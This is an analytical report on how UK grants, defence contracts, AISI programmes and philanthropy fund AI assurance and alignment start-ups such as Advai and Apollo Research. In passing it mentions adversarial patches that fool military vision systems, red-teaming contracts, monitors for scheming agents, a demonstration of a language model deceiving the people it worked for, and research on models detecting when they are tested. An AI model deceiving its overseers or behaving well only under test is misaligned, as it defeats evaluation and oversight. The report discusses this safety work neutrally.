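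The evidence on openness is mixed. All three competitions reject projects that don't produce "defensible" intellectual property, meaning something the firm can own or otherwise stop competitors from copying. Applicants must also estimate the size of their market. A researcher who wants to publish a new test for deceptive models and let everyone use it would struggle to meet these conditions, even at a charity that could claim all its costs.

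The benchmarking competition requires each project to publish a test dataset, instructions and software that outsiders can run. A firm can sell access to the full dataset and give away the part that people need to compare models. TAIBOM similarly develops both commercial tools and international standards that other companies can use, and it isn't tied to one industry. Public agencies can get open results from commercial firms by requiring them in the grant terms. Innovate UK did so in 2026 for health and materials, and the same terms could work for assurance.

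### What became of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund

The AI Assurance Innovation Fund looked like a better fit for assurance firms, and the government said it would open for applications in spring 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes a broad scope, including research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods. The fund focuses on tools that can keep up with highly capable AI systems.

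Most of the money appears to have gone to a laboratory instead. In January 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (DSIT) chose the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which specialises in the science of measurement, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. The contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT and runs from April 2026 to March 2030, according to DSIT's public procurement notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). DSIT awarded it without competition, saying that for technical reasons it had no reasonable alternative to NPL.

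ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, calls it a "central pillar" of the fund, and NPL calls it a "cornerstone". These descriptions suggest, but don't quite prove, that the £10.5 million comes out of the £11 million. If it does, only £500,000 is left for everything else, about as much as the Fairness Innovation Challenge gave to four teams.

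The spring round doesn't seem to have opened on time. In September 2026, techUK's *One year on* (2026), an invitation to an industry event, still raised the question of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The OECD's entry, last updated in July, lists the fund as active but names no winners. According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, guests at the event on 10 November would hear about "future funding and support opportunities". The centre may therefore pass some money on to firms, but there is no sign that any assurance firm has won an award from the fund.

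The reorganisation of government can't explain the missed spring date, because it was announced in July 2026, but it may have added to the delay. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that DSIT's work would move to other departments. AISI and AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, and much of the innovation work went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

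The centre could still be a good use of the money. The government's best argument was that no single firm will pay for methods everyone can use, and reliable measurement is such a method. NPL's contract covers research on evaluating highly capable AI and help for companies that want to check whether their products work. If two firms test the same chatbot and reach different results, the centre could help find out which test is wrong, which would make it easier for good firms to prove their quality.

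That could take years, though, and it won't pay a start-up's staff in the meantime. Advai's chief technology officer was on a panel at the launch, so at least one assurance firm is interested in the centre. A firm that had planned its budget around a grant in spring 2026 would have had to find the money elsewhere.

### Sovereign AI as investor and customer

The state also buys shares in AI companies through Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes other help, including up to a million hours of computing time per start-up on specialised AI chips. At an illustrative £2 an hour, a million hours would be worth £2 million, 57 times the largest Discovery grant to a small firm.

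"Trust & assurance" is one of Sovereign AI's priority areas for computing time. Applicants must also have a plausible way to grow and a need for the amount of computing on offer. Many assurance firms don't need that much. A firm that attacks a chatbot through its customer interface needs far less than one that trains its own models to study how they fail. It is unclear whether any assurance firm has received computing time or equity from Sovereign AI.

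A third part of the offer may suit assurance firms better. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes a scheme, launched in August, under which the government pays start-ups to solve particular problems. One of the first four challenges, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is to find ways to test and control AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The government can pay partly upfront, and firms keep the intellectual property they create. A small firm could take on this work without match funding or a long wait to be paid.

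The agent challenge isn't tied to one industry, and Sovereign AI says it prefers solutions that many organisations can adopt, such as those built on open-source software. The challenge is probably the best opportunity these public schemes currently offer assurance firms.

None had won a contract by early December. The scheme had grown to £180 million by then, and the Cabinet Office named its first two winners on 2 December in *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Neither is an assurance firm. Doubleword will receive £2 million to make AI models cheaper to run. Arondite will receive £3.1 million, about 60% of the money awarded so far, to help the Ministry of Defence switch between AI models from different suppliers. According to Wraight (2026), in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, the two contracts use less than 3%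 of the budget, the government has yet to name a winner for the agent challenge, and a second round opens on 7 December.

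## The case for defence as the first customer

Sovereign AI's scheme is new, but defence bodies have paid start-ups to test AI since at least 2020, when the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) first funded Advai. DASA's April 2025 case study, *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, presents Advai as proof that defence money can build an assurance industry, and makes the argument partly in the words of Advai's chief executive, David Sully.

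Defence has good reasons to pay for testing before any law requires it. A military system that makes a mistake can kill people. Karner and colleagues, who interviewed officials and suppliers in defence, security and policing, list the risk of such errors among the main reasons for demand. Buyers also want to check AI suppliers' claims, and many lack the staff to do it themselves.

Sully says nobody foresaw the boom in generative AI, but Advai's work on how AI fails gave it a large advantage when the boom came. Defence paid for that early work in full, whereas Innovate UK would have expected the firm to cover at least 30% of the cost. He also thinks Britain needs bodies like DASA to support its own assurance firms, because most leading AI research now happens inside private companies.

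DASA and Advai both benefit from presenting this history as a success. Karner and colleagues support the point about errors but complicate the one about timing. Intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when few outside firms could check it, so they built their own teams and still do most of the work themselves. They needed assurance first but became poor customers for it. The armed forces are better customers because they lack the skills and resources to do all their own assurance. Several interviewees called outside suppliers "critical" there.

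### How a DASA contract works

Through its Open Call, DASA let firms propose ideas that the armed forces hadn't asked for. According to DASA's *Overarching Competition Document*, experts from the Ministry of Defence, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), other departments and the front-line commands judged whether each idea was desirable, feasible and viable. Officials then chose the winners, taking the budget into account. Before signing a contract, a winner had to pass a cyber security check, and DASA vetted each researcher on the project.

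The winner got a research contract, so DASA took no shares and asked for no match funding. The firm quoted a fixed price, which could include a profit, according to DASA's FAQ for applicants, *Open Call for Innovation*. UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), which has since replaced DASA, pays in up to six stages, each after the firm delivers something officials can check, and holds back at least 20% of the price until the end.

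Suppose a firm wins a £300,000 contract paid in five equal stages, spends evenly and makes no profit. It spends £60,000 on each stage and gets the money back on delivery, so it is never more than £60,000 out of pocket if the government pays promptly. In the earlier example, the firm with a £300,000 grant covering 70% of its costs was about £203,600 short just before the last payment.

However, DASA wouldn't pay for patents or for turning an idea into a commercial product, so a firm with a good prototype still needed an investor or another customer.

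Under the usual terms, *DEFCON 705* (2021), the ministry's standard condition for research that it funds in full, the firm keeps what it invents. In return, any government department, the armed forces and the police can use the results for free. The ministry can also pass the results in confidence to another company working on a British defence contract, even a competitor. That competitor gets no right to use them outside defence, so the firm can still sell to banks without competing against a free copy.

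Technology the firm had before the project gets more protection. The firm can describe it in a separate "limited rights" version of its results, which UKDI promises not to release outside government. A start-up whose product depends on software that investors paid for has good reason to keep that software separate from what it develops in the project.

If the firm sells its invention, it must make sure the government keeps its rights. The condition doesn't require the new owner to be British, and DASA accepted bids from foreign companies too. Both facts weaken the argument that these contracts leave Britain with an industry of its own.

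### What replaced DASA

The Ministry of Defence launched UKDI in July 2025 to combine DASA with several other innovation teams. UKDI's *A new era for Defence Innovation* promised a budget of at least £400 million a year and full operation by July 2026. The government's directory entry for the *Defence and Security Accelerator* gives DASA's closing date as 2 February 2026.

The reorganisation interrupted the kind of funding Advai had used. DASA closed the Open Call on 13 January 2026 and expected a new service to open before July. UKDI reopened part of the call on 3 August, for security rather than defence. A firm can win up to £350,000 for a project of up to 12 months, which is close to the size of Advai's contracts. But UKDI's listed priorities for the first round included border security, cyber resilience and crowd screening, not AI testing.

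In December, according to its *Live funding opportunities*, UKDI was still developing its route for new defence ideas and had paused its loans to defence innovators. It plans more Open Call rounds from January 2027, but each will run only if its backers fund it. So for most of 2026, a start-up like Advai had no open call where it could submit its own idea for testing military AI.

The £400 million is also a misleading guide to what small firms can win. UKDI (2026) reports that DASA's competitions allocated £8.6 million between July and September 2025, including £1.8 million in one Open Call round. That round could pay for about six £300,000 contracts across every kind of defence technology. The newer figures leave out the winners' names, which makes awards harder to trace.

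### Advai's contracts in the public registers

Older awards are easier to trace. DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funding* (2017), a collection of award lists that the agency updated until 2024, includes £184,832 for Advai in 2020–21. Contracts Finder (2022) shows a £296,415 contract that started in September 2022, and Contracts Finder (2023) shows another, worth £314,434, that started in January 2023.

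DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts*, the list for 2022–23, also has two awards to Advai, for £296,415 and £314,434, under a scheme called Rapid Impact. These are almost certainly two of the contracts already described, not a fourth and fifth, because the sums match exactly. Contracts Finder's *Schedule 2*, an attachment to the smaller contract, confirms that match by giving DASA's reference number. The match for the larger one rests on the sum alone.

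The three contracts total £795,681 when each is counted once. Adding the two registers together gives about £1.41 million, due to double counting. The true total is probably above £795,681, because Dstl later bought a second phase of one project directly.

| Period | What the government bought | Value to Advai |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Methods of attacking and defending AI systems | £184,832 |
| September 2022 to September 2023 | A "one shot" attack on computer vision | £296,415 |
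| January to December 2023 | Physical patches that confuse computer vision | £314,434 |
| Announced November 2025 | The AI Model Arena, for comparing suppliers' models | Not stated |
| December 2025 | Data science support for the Defence AI Centre | Part of £17.5 million for five firms |

Bids for the second and third contracts both closed on 27 April 2022. One contract started just over four months later and the other nearly nine months later, so Advai needed other money to pay its staff while it waited.

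The £17.5 million in the last row covers all five parts of a framework, which is an agreement that sets the terms for later orders. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025), a contract award notice, names Advai as one of five winners, but the ministry gave no separate figure for Advai. Advai won the part for data science, while AI assurance went to Deloitte, the large consultancy. Advai may not have bid for the assurance work, but early research contracts don't guarantee a specialist the larger orders that come later.

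### From deceiving AI to comparing suppliers

Advai's early projects were about making AI fail. In an adversarial attack, someone changes an image or a piece of text, often in a way that people don't notice, so that an AI system misreads it. For the 2023 contract, Advai worked on printed patterns that make AI systems misread real objects. Sully says an AI-controlled drone might read a van as a tree or miss a vehicle. In the second phase, Advai developed patterns that resemble ordinary ones and work even when the attacker can't see inside the AI system.

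These attacks can also serve as tests that help a buyer choose between suppliers, since a small change to an image may defeat one supplier's model but not another's. The Royal Navy worked with Advai and a Home Office unit on the ministry's first independent side-by-side tests of models from several suppliers.

The AI Model Arena builds on that work. *Launching the AI Model Arena*, the Defence AI Centre's November 2025 announcement, describes a platform that can assess up to 100 models at once on military tasks, measuring their performance, reliability, robustness and security. The best models go on to fuller testing, and suppliers get feedback to help them improve. The centre aimed to have the Arena running by March 2026, but it is unclear whether it met that date.

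So defence first bought ways to break a model and later a way to choose one, which is much closer to what companies need. A bank has to compare suppliers' models, but has no use for a pattern that hides a van. DASA says Advai now offers commercial customers independent checks and benchmarks, automated stress tests, live monitoring for weaknesses, and protection against people extracting private data. DASA credits its own early investment for this growth, but Advai also had Innovate UK support, and demand from companies might have led it to the same products anyway.

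### Security investors and programmes for small firms

The National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) was also a partner in the Arena. This government fund invests in companies whose technology has both civilian and security uses. The Defence AI Centre didn't say what NSSIF contributed, so the partnership doesn't show that the fund owns shares in Advai.

NSSIF invested in Agon, which is building a "virtual battlefield" where developers can train and test military AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), the round was worth $70 million and valued the company at $450 million. Sovereign AI also invested, as did private funds including Lakestar, an early backer of Mindgard, so the state provided only part of the $70 million. Agon also develops its own AI models, so it isn't a third-party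 checker.

Foreign and international funds make similar investments. RevEng.AI, a London start-up, searches software for hidden flaws and malicious code. It examines the compiled program that a computer runs, so it doesn't need the source code. This is useful when a supplier keeps its code secret, or when an AI wrote the code and nobody read it.

Page and Lunden (2026) reported in *RevEng.AI lands $15M to defend against the unintended risks of AI* that the company raised $15 million in May 2026. The NATO Innovation Fund led the round. In-Q-Tel, an American investor with links to the CIA, also invested, as did commercial funds.

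RevEng.AI got cash and access to customers. Its founder, James Patrick-Evans, said the NATO fund's backing gave the company a network of contacts in government, defence and critical infrastructure. But founders usually praise new investors, and introductions don't always lead to sales. RevEng.AI says it already works with defence customers, and it had been through a start-up programme run by the National Cyber Security Centre, so its investors may have strengthened a direction it had already taken.

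The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership of government, universities and companies, seems to offer start-ups contacts but no funding. It put six small firms in touch with researchers, officials and companies that use AI in high-stakes settings (LASR, 2024). It chose three more for a later programme, including Tikos, which is developing an assurance platform for defence, infrastructure and finance (Plexal, *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups set to strengthen critical AI*). Cisco and the government sponsored that programme, but the organisers mention no payments to the firms. The contacts could help a start-up with investors find customers, but would do little for one about to run out of money.

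### Attack tools and secrecy

One objection to defence funding is that attack tools also help attackers. A pattern that hides a van from an enemy drone protects British soldiers, but an enemy could use it against a British drone. The titles of Advai's two contracts in the 2022–23 list mention only attacks and manipulation.

DASA rightly replies that such tools are invaluable for finding weaknesses, and commercial security firms such as Mindgard attack their customers' systems for the same reason. But a bank that pays for an attack on its own chatbot wants to fix any flaw it finds, while a military buyer that finds a flaw in an adversary's system may prefer that nobody fixes it.

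Secrecy could therefore keep useful findings from everyone else. Under *DEFCON 705*, a firm may publish its results if the work is classified as OFFICIAL, the lowest level, but it must give the ministry 45 working days' notice, and the ministry can object on grounds of national interest. DASA required Open Call projects to stay at OFFICIAL, so early research often faces this delay and a possible veto. DASA's *Competition Document* for another programme, Innovation in Support of Operations, also banned press releases and blog posts about a contract without written approval.

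At higher classifications, firms have no such right to publish. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) criticises the secrecy of military AI and its reliance on private contractors, and worries that weak safeguards could threaten human control. When a firm can't publish what it found in a military system, the public has to trust the ministry's account of the checks.

Secrecy causes problems inside government too. Karner and colleagues found that organisations were often unaware of what their peers had learned about assurance. One exception is GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which released its record-keeping system for AI models as open-source software.

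### Foreign investors and national security screening

Defence work can also make it harder to sell a company. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer needs government approval to acquire more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including defence and some uses of AI. The rule applies to both British and foreign buyers, and a deal that goes ahead without the required approval is void. The government can examine smaller purchases if they give an investor real influence over a company's decisions.

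Many venture investments fall below the threshold, as Geordie's $30 million round probably did. The bigger risk comes when a foreign company wants to buy the whole firm, since venture funds depend on such sales for their returns. Investors who expect the government to block the most likely buyers will pay less for their shares, or invest elsewhere.

Supporters of defence work can answer that money from allies is often welcome, as with In-Q-Tel's investment in RevEng.AI. It is hard to know how many other investors the law has put off, because there is no public record of investors who decided not to make an offer, though the government does publish notices of the deals it blocks or restricts.

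Export controls can shrink the market further. DASA rejected applicants who couldn't confirm they could get any export licences they needed. A tool for deceiving military drones is more likely to need a licence than one for checking a bank's chatbot, so a firm that wants customers worldwide may prefer to build the chatbot tool.

### What happens when a contract ends

Small contracts also tend to end before larger ones begin. Hussain (2026), a former buyer in the ministry who is now an investor, writes in *How To Start a Defence Tech Startup in the UK* that a start-up usually builds a working prototype under a small contract, impresses the soldiers who test it and then hears nothing for eighteen months. If a small team costs £300,000 a year, keeping it for those eighteen months costs £450,000, more than any of Advai's three early contracts.

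Karner and colleagues found the same weakness in assurance. They say supply is limited partly by a lack of long-term funding, which gives firms little reason to build products for defence if they can't tell whether a project will outlast its pilot. Small firms may also be unable to risk a contract that would cost them the rights to their tool. Buyers are waiting for money too, since much of the funding for autonomous military systems won't arrive until 2027.

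Supporters can point to Advai, which went on to win more work from Dstl and the Defence AI Centre. Arondite, which doesn't sell assurance, has also grown through defence work. According to the Cabinet Office, it recently won a multi-million-pound Royal Navy contract and tripled its staff to 80 in 2026. But both companies survived, and government case studies rarely feature those that ran out of money. A fairer test would compare firms that won defence work with similar firms that bid and lost, as American researchers have done with defence grants.

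Much of the long-term defence money for testing goes to a large company, QinetiQ. It tests equipment at 16 ministry sites under a long-term agreement, and in 2025 the ministry announced a £1.5 billion contract for equipment testing. The contract is worth nearly 1,900 times the total of Advai's three early contracts, although it covers far more than AI.

Karner and colleagues suggest multi-year partnerships between public bodies and private firms. Three years of steady orders could be worth more to a start-up than a larger one-off award, because the company could hire people, get them cleared for secret work and show investors a reliable income.

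## The case for AI Security Institute research grants

Defence buyers want tests of the systems they use, but alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, has few customers. That is partly because much of it concerns models more powerful than today's. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. He warned that highly capable systems with the wrong aims could act in ways nobody can control, and said progress on alignment was too slow compared with the pace of AI development.

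AISI also wants people from outside the AI companies, and from fields such as economics and cognitive science, to work on the problem. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, agreed in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, saying the field needs independent teams that test different assumptions. At the time, OpenAI was giving £5.6 million to AISI's largest grant programme, about a fifth of the total, which raises questions about independence.

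The funding figures mostly support Irving. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. AISI and its partners started with £15 million (about $20 million) in July 2025, which added a lot to a small field. But the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public body, had already announced £59 million for a single programme, Safeguarded AI.

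### Three grant programmes

AISI has run three programmes, and companies had a different position in each.

| Programme | Total | Each grant | Subject | Who could get a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | At most £4 million | Up to £200,000 | Risks from using AI in healthcare, finance, transport and similar systems | Universities, businesses and non-profits |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Misuse of AI, protection of critical systems, human oversight | Academic institutions and non-profits |
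| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Designing AI that doesn't attempt harmful actions, and stopping AI that does | Mainly academic institutions and non-profits |

The systemic grants came first. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, AISI received over 300 applications from Britain and abroad, and more than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82. An expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20 projects lasting about a year.

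The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced £5 million, enough for 25 grants of the maximum size. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* invites proposals for research that wouldn't happen without the money and excludes companies, but the notice on Contracts Finder (2025) marks the fund as suitable for small and medium-sized businesses. The fund closed on 1 August 2025, and AISI doesn't appear to have published a list of winners.

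The Alignment Project is much larger because AISI shares the cost with other governments, charities, investors and AI companies. A tool that checks a recruitment system for bias wouldn't qualify for its funding, but software that stops an AI agent from taking dangerous actions might. Security and privacy work qualifies only if it is linked to AI safety and security risks.

### The first Alignment Project round

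The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, and the project funded 60, or about 7.5% of applications, in eight countries.

Divided among 60 grants, £27 million averages £450,000 each, which would fund a team that costs £300,000 a year for 18 months. The average cash grant may be lower, because the government first described the £27 million as money available for alignment research, and the total may include computing credits. If £5 million of it were credits, the average cash grant would be about £367,000.

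Applying was more worthwhile than the odds alone suggest because AISI rejected most applicants after a short first form, which asked for at most 1,200 words on the problem, the timetable and the budget. If that form took £1,000 of staff time and the full application another £5,000, the 800 first forms and 101 full applications would have cost about £1.3 million in total, or £22,000 for each grant won. The similar estimate for Innovate UK's Discovery competition was £150,000 per grant.

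A shortage of strong proposals may have held alignment back as much as the lack of money Irving complains about. AISI rejected seven in eight applicants at the first stage, where it judged quality, and funded most of those it shortlisted. But it may have kept the shortlist short to match its budget, and another £12 million arrived between the launch and the awards.

### Which organisations won

AISI's announcement highlights three projects, none of them British or run by a company. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for an AI system designed to be safe from the start. (Bengio is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest when it assesses applications, and a separate selection board makes the final decision.) Another grant went to economists at Yale and MIT, who will study how rules and incentives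 could keep AI systems under control. The third went to researchers at Stanford, who will try to make AI training more predictable.

Other winners have announced their own awards. Stanford's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects at the university, one on how training can produce a dangerous model and one on what data a system needs to learn people's honest preferences. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, got two years of funding for five full-time researchers.

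These six projects are a tenth of the total, and well-known researchers abroad are more likely to attract publicity than a small British firm, so the six don't indicate how many of the other 54 involve startups.

The list of systemic grants gives a better picture because it covers all 20 projects. All have a British lead. Universities lead 17, and the Alan Turing Institute and the Health and Safety Executive's research centre lead one each. Only one company, Newtons Tree, won a grant by itself, for a project on bringing language models into clinical use and overseeing them. It received at most £200,000, or 5% of the largest sum the programme could have paid out.

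Three other businesses appear as partners. Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics joined King's College London in a project on training people to work with AI-controlled machines, and Emlyn Square, which seems to be a private firm, joined the Health and Safety Executive. None of the four businesses is a well-known supplier of AI assurance or security, although Newtons Tree's project is close to assurance work.

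Businesses could apply for these grants on their own, so the eligibility rules don't explain why only one won. AISI hasn't said how many of the 300 applications came from companies. If only 15 did, one winner would be about the normal success rate. If 100 did, reviewers were probably much less keen on companies than on universities.

### Whether the grants suit universities better

The payment terms of the AI Security Institute's grants don't really support critics' claim that open, project-based grants are designed for universities. According to the Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a grant covers all eligible costs, including salaries and a share of rent and administration. Recipients claim these costs monthly in arrears, after reporting on their milestones.

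If AISI paid promptly, a firm that spent a £300,000 grant evenly over a year would have to cover about £25,000 at a time while it waited for payment. A small company could manage that far more easily than the £203,600 shortfall in the earlier example of a 70% grant.

The project also lets recipients deliver code, prototypes or services instead of academic papers, and applicants can list patents and products among their past achievements. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general, so the work can last longer than a typical Innovate UK project.

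The Alignment Project separates applicants by legal form. Non-profits and academic institutions typically receive grants, while companies "may receive venture capital investment" in exchange for shares. Companies could apply, but only some of the project's funders would consider them, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says they would face additional terms. This put a British startup that wanted £300,000 for alignment research without selling shares at a disadvantage, whatever the merits of its proposal.

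Under subsidy law, organisations that sell goods or services may also be ineligible if they have received over £315,000 in three financial years as minimal financial assistance, a category of small subsidy. AISI applies this limit to grants in that category in one answer, and to grant funding more generally in another. On the broader reading, NquiringMinds's £740,263 grant for TAIBOM would have disqualified it, and the firms with the most experience of public research would be the first to lose access.

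Grant recipients keep their inventions, but they give the Alignment Project a free, permanent, worldwide licence, which the project can pass on to others. This matters little to a university that plans to publish its results, but a startup might lose its best customers, because the project's backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The startup would need to know which of them could use the licence. The Ministry of Defence's usual terms are safer for a firm in this respect, because another contractor that receives the results can't use them outside defence.

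The objection is right about who gets the money, though the main cause is eligibility and ownership rather than the project format. Apollo Research, the London group that tests models for scheming, won a project grant from another funder. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, lists Apollo in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* among 11 recipients that shared over $5 million. Apollo's project was to build monitors that spot scheming by AI agents. Its work is mostly research, which makes it a better candidate for such grants than a firm selling compliance software.

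A company can also get funding through a university. The Alignment Project pays an eligible lead organisation, which can then pay its partners. This would suit university spinouts such as Mindgard, whose founder still runs a laboratory at Lancaster. The laboratory could apply with the company as a partner, although the university would control the budget.

Firms may benefit from the grants even if they don't receive one. The ELLIS researchers are studying whether a model can detect when it is being tested. If a model behaves well only during tests, an assurance firm can't rely on its test results, so a published solution would help every firm that tests models. As with shared assurance methods, the benefit doesn't depend on the researchers being British or running a company.

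### Computing credits, advice and investment

Recipients can get cloud computing credits as well as cash. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in credits, or about £83,000 for each of the 60 projects if they shared them equally. The credits would help a team that trains or modifies models much more than one that writes proofs.

AISI's researchers also give advice. Each shortlisted applicant worked for a few weeks with a research sponsor, who helped improve the plan and budget but didn't sit on the panel that judged the application. After an award, the two sides typically talk once a month. This advice could be worth more to a startup than the credits, because AISI has privileged access to leading models and knows which problems with its tests remain unsolved. It may also steer the research towards AISI's interests, as the sponsor can suggest changes before the application is final.

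The Alignment Project was meant to support companies through private investment. Its backers include the venture investors Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures, and AISI said they would receive shares in return for their money, as is standard. No company appears to have announced an investment through this route. In July 2025 the government listed venture capital as one of the project's three kinds of support, but by February 2026 it was describing grants, computing and mentorship instead. AISI's website still offers the investment, so the backers may have made deals privately or found no company they wanted to invest in.

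A startup could approach these investors without AISI, so the project would add the most if AISI's view of the research helped an investor who couldn't judge it alone.

### The second round did not open

In February 2026 the government said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer, and *Our priority research areas*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), gave the same date. But AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026".

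AISI's move to the Cabinet Office may have disrupted its plans, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Because of the change and the delay to the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, a firm relying on two of the government's best-known offers for AI testing and safety had nowhere to apply that spring or summer.

AISI expects to run more "academic grant programs". If it means "academic" literally, startups will have even less chance of a grant than they had in 2025.

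### AISI as a customer

AISI also buys work from outside organisations, and its contracts are a separate source of income from its grants. It could buy quickly, awarding two early contracts directly, without a competition. Both began in February 2024. Contracts Finder (2024) records one for cyber evaluations and advice on safeguards, which ended in April and rose in value from £195,434 to £293,151 when AISI extended it. Contracts Finder's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024) records the other, worth £160,750, in which people attacked AI models to find their weaknesses.

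Later contracts went to a mixture of companies and research organisations.

| Supplier | Work | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty, London | Modelling how attackers might get past the safeguards on advanced AI | £298,630 |
| Smarter Society, London | Running a fund that pays for outside evaluations | £2.3 million |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities | £5 million |
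| RAND Europe | Methods for monitoring AI risks in critical infrastructure | £348,959 |

Faculty, a London AI company, did its work between November 2024 and March 2025, according to BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). The largest contract went to Rethink Priorities, which is better known for non-profit research than for selling tests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology hired it to provide research and evaluations to inform officials' decisions about AI security risks, according to Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* lists the RAND contract.

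Smarter Society's contract may have reached more small firms than any of the others. AISI wanted to "massively increase" its stock of tests for dangerous capabilities, and according to Contracts Finder (2025), the £2.3 million was for administering the fund that would find them. That is a large sum for about five months' work, so it probably included payments to whoever built the tests. The notice doesn't name the recipients, which could be British startups, universities or foreign firms.

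Faculty and Smarter Society together won about £2.6 million, 13 times the maximum Newtons Tree could have received from the systemic grants. Even if Smarter Society passed on nearly all of its share, AISI has paid companies more as a customer than through that programme.

A researcher with a grant proposes the question and usually expects to publish the answer, while a firm contracted to run a test works to a question and deadline set by AISI, which may keep the answer private if it would help someone misuse a model. The firm can include a profit in its price and, if the contract allows, reuse what it learns for other customers. The £315,000 limit doesn't apply to a service sold at a market price. A contract is probably the better deal for a company that already tests models, but it is little help to one with an unproven idea about how to make future models safe, because AISI has to know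 what it wants before it can write the tender.

AISI wants its purchases to support an industry. One of its tenders, which Intelapp's *AI Strategic Business Partner* reproduces, describes contracts with evaluation partners as a way to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace". But AISI may need these firms less as it grows. It has hired over 100 technical staff and could end up doing most of its own testing, as Britain's intelligence agencies do. The £5 million contract suggests otherwise, since AISI signed it in 2025, when it already had a large research team.

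## The case for philanthropic seed money followed by mission-minded investors

A small group with an unproven idea for making future models safe is unlikely to win a contract or a grant from AISI, so it needs another way to pay its staff. Some people in AI safety recommend raising the money in two steps. Donors first pay for the research, when it has no customers. If customers appear later, the group becomes a company and sells shares to mission-minded investors.

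The order matters because donors and investors expect different things. Suppose six researchers cost $1.2 million a year and need three years to find out whether their idea works. Donors can spend the $3.6 million and accept a useful published result in return. A venture fund aiming for a tenfold return would want $36 million back, so it would probably push the team to start selling much sooner. But once the company has a product, it may need more money than donors can give.

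### Apollo Research's donors

Apollo Research has followed this route further than any other British organisation described here. It launched in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. Rethink Priorities, whose British arm later won AISI's £5 million contract, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving donations on Apollo's behalf and taking legal responsibility for them. In its launch announcement, Apollo said it was $1.4 million short for its first year and could use another $7 million to $10 million.

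The founders were already considering a for-profit company. They said the choice would depend on how much donors gave and whether they found a product that made AI safer. They thought they might sell audits, red-teaming or tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. But they were wary of the incentives, and would have preferred donors or governments to pay for everything.

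Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest donor. Its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. Apollo put its total cost per person at about $200,000 a year in *Apollo Research*, a page on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. At that rate, the grant would have paid for nearly eight people for a year, about the size of the starting team. Open Philanthropy later gave another $2,178,700 for general support, which Apollo could spend as it needed.

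Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the other main donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which recommends grants for him and other donors, lists money from Tallinn to Apollo through three channels. These amounts may overlap, so the table below includes only the largest, $490,000. The table also includes $251,000 listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

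| Donor | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | June 2023 | $1,535,480 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2023 | $490,000 |
| Donors through Manifund | 2023 to 2024 | $329,409 |
| Open Philanthropy | After the 2023 grant | $2,178,700 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $251,000 |

Open Philanthropy gave 78% of the $4.8 million in the table, and Tallinn gave 15%.

The early donations to Apollo Research paid for work with few obvious buyers. For the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the team built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived the people it was working for. Apollo Research (2024) reports that its interpretability researchers also published three papers in the first year and that a small team worked on AI governance.

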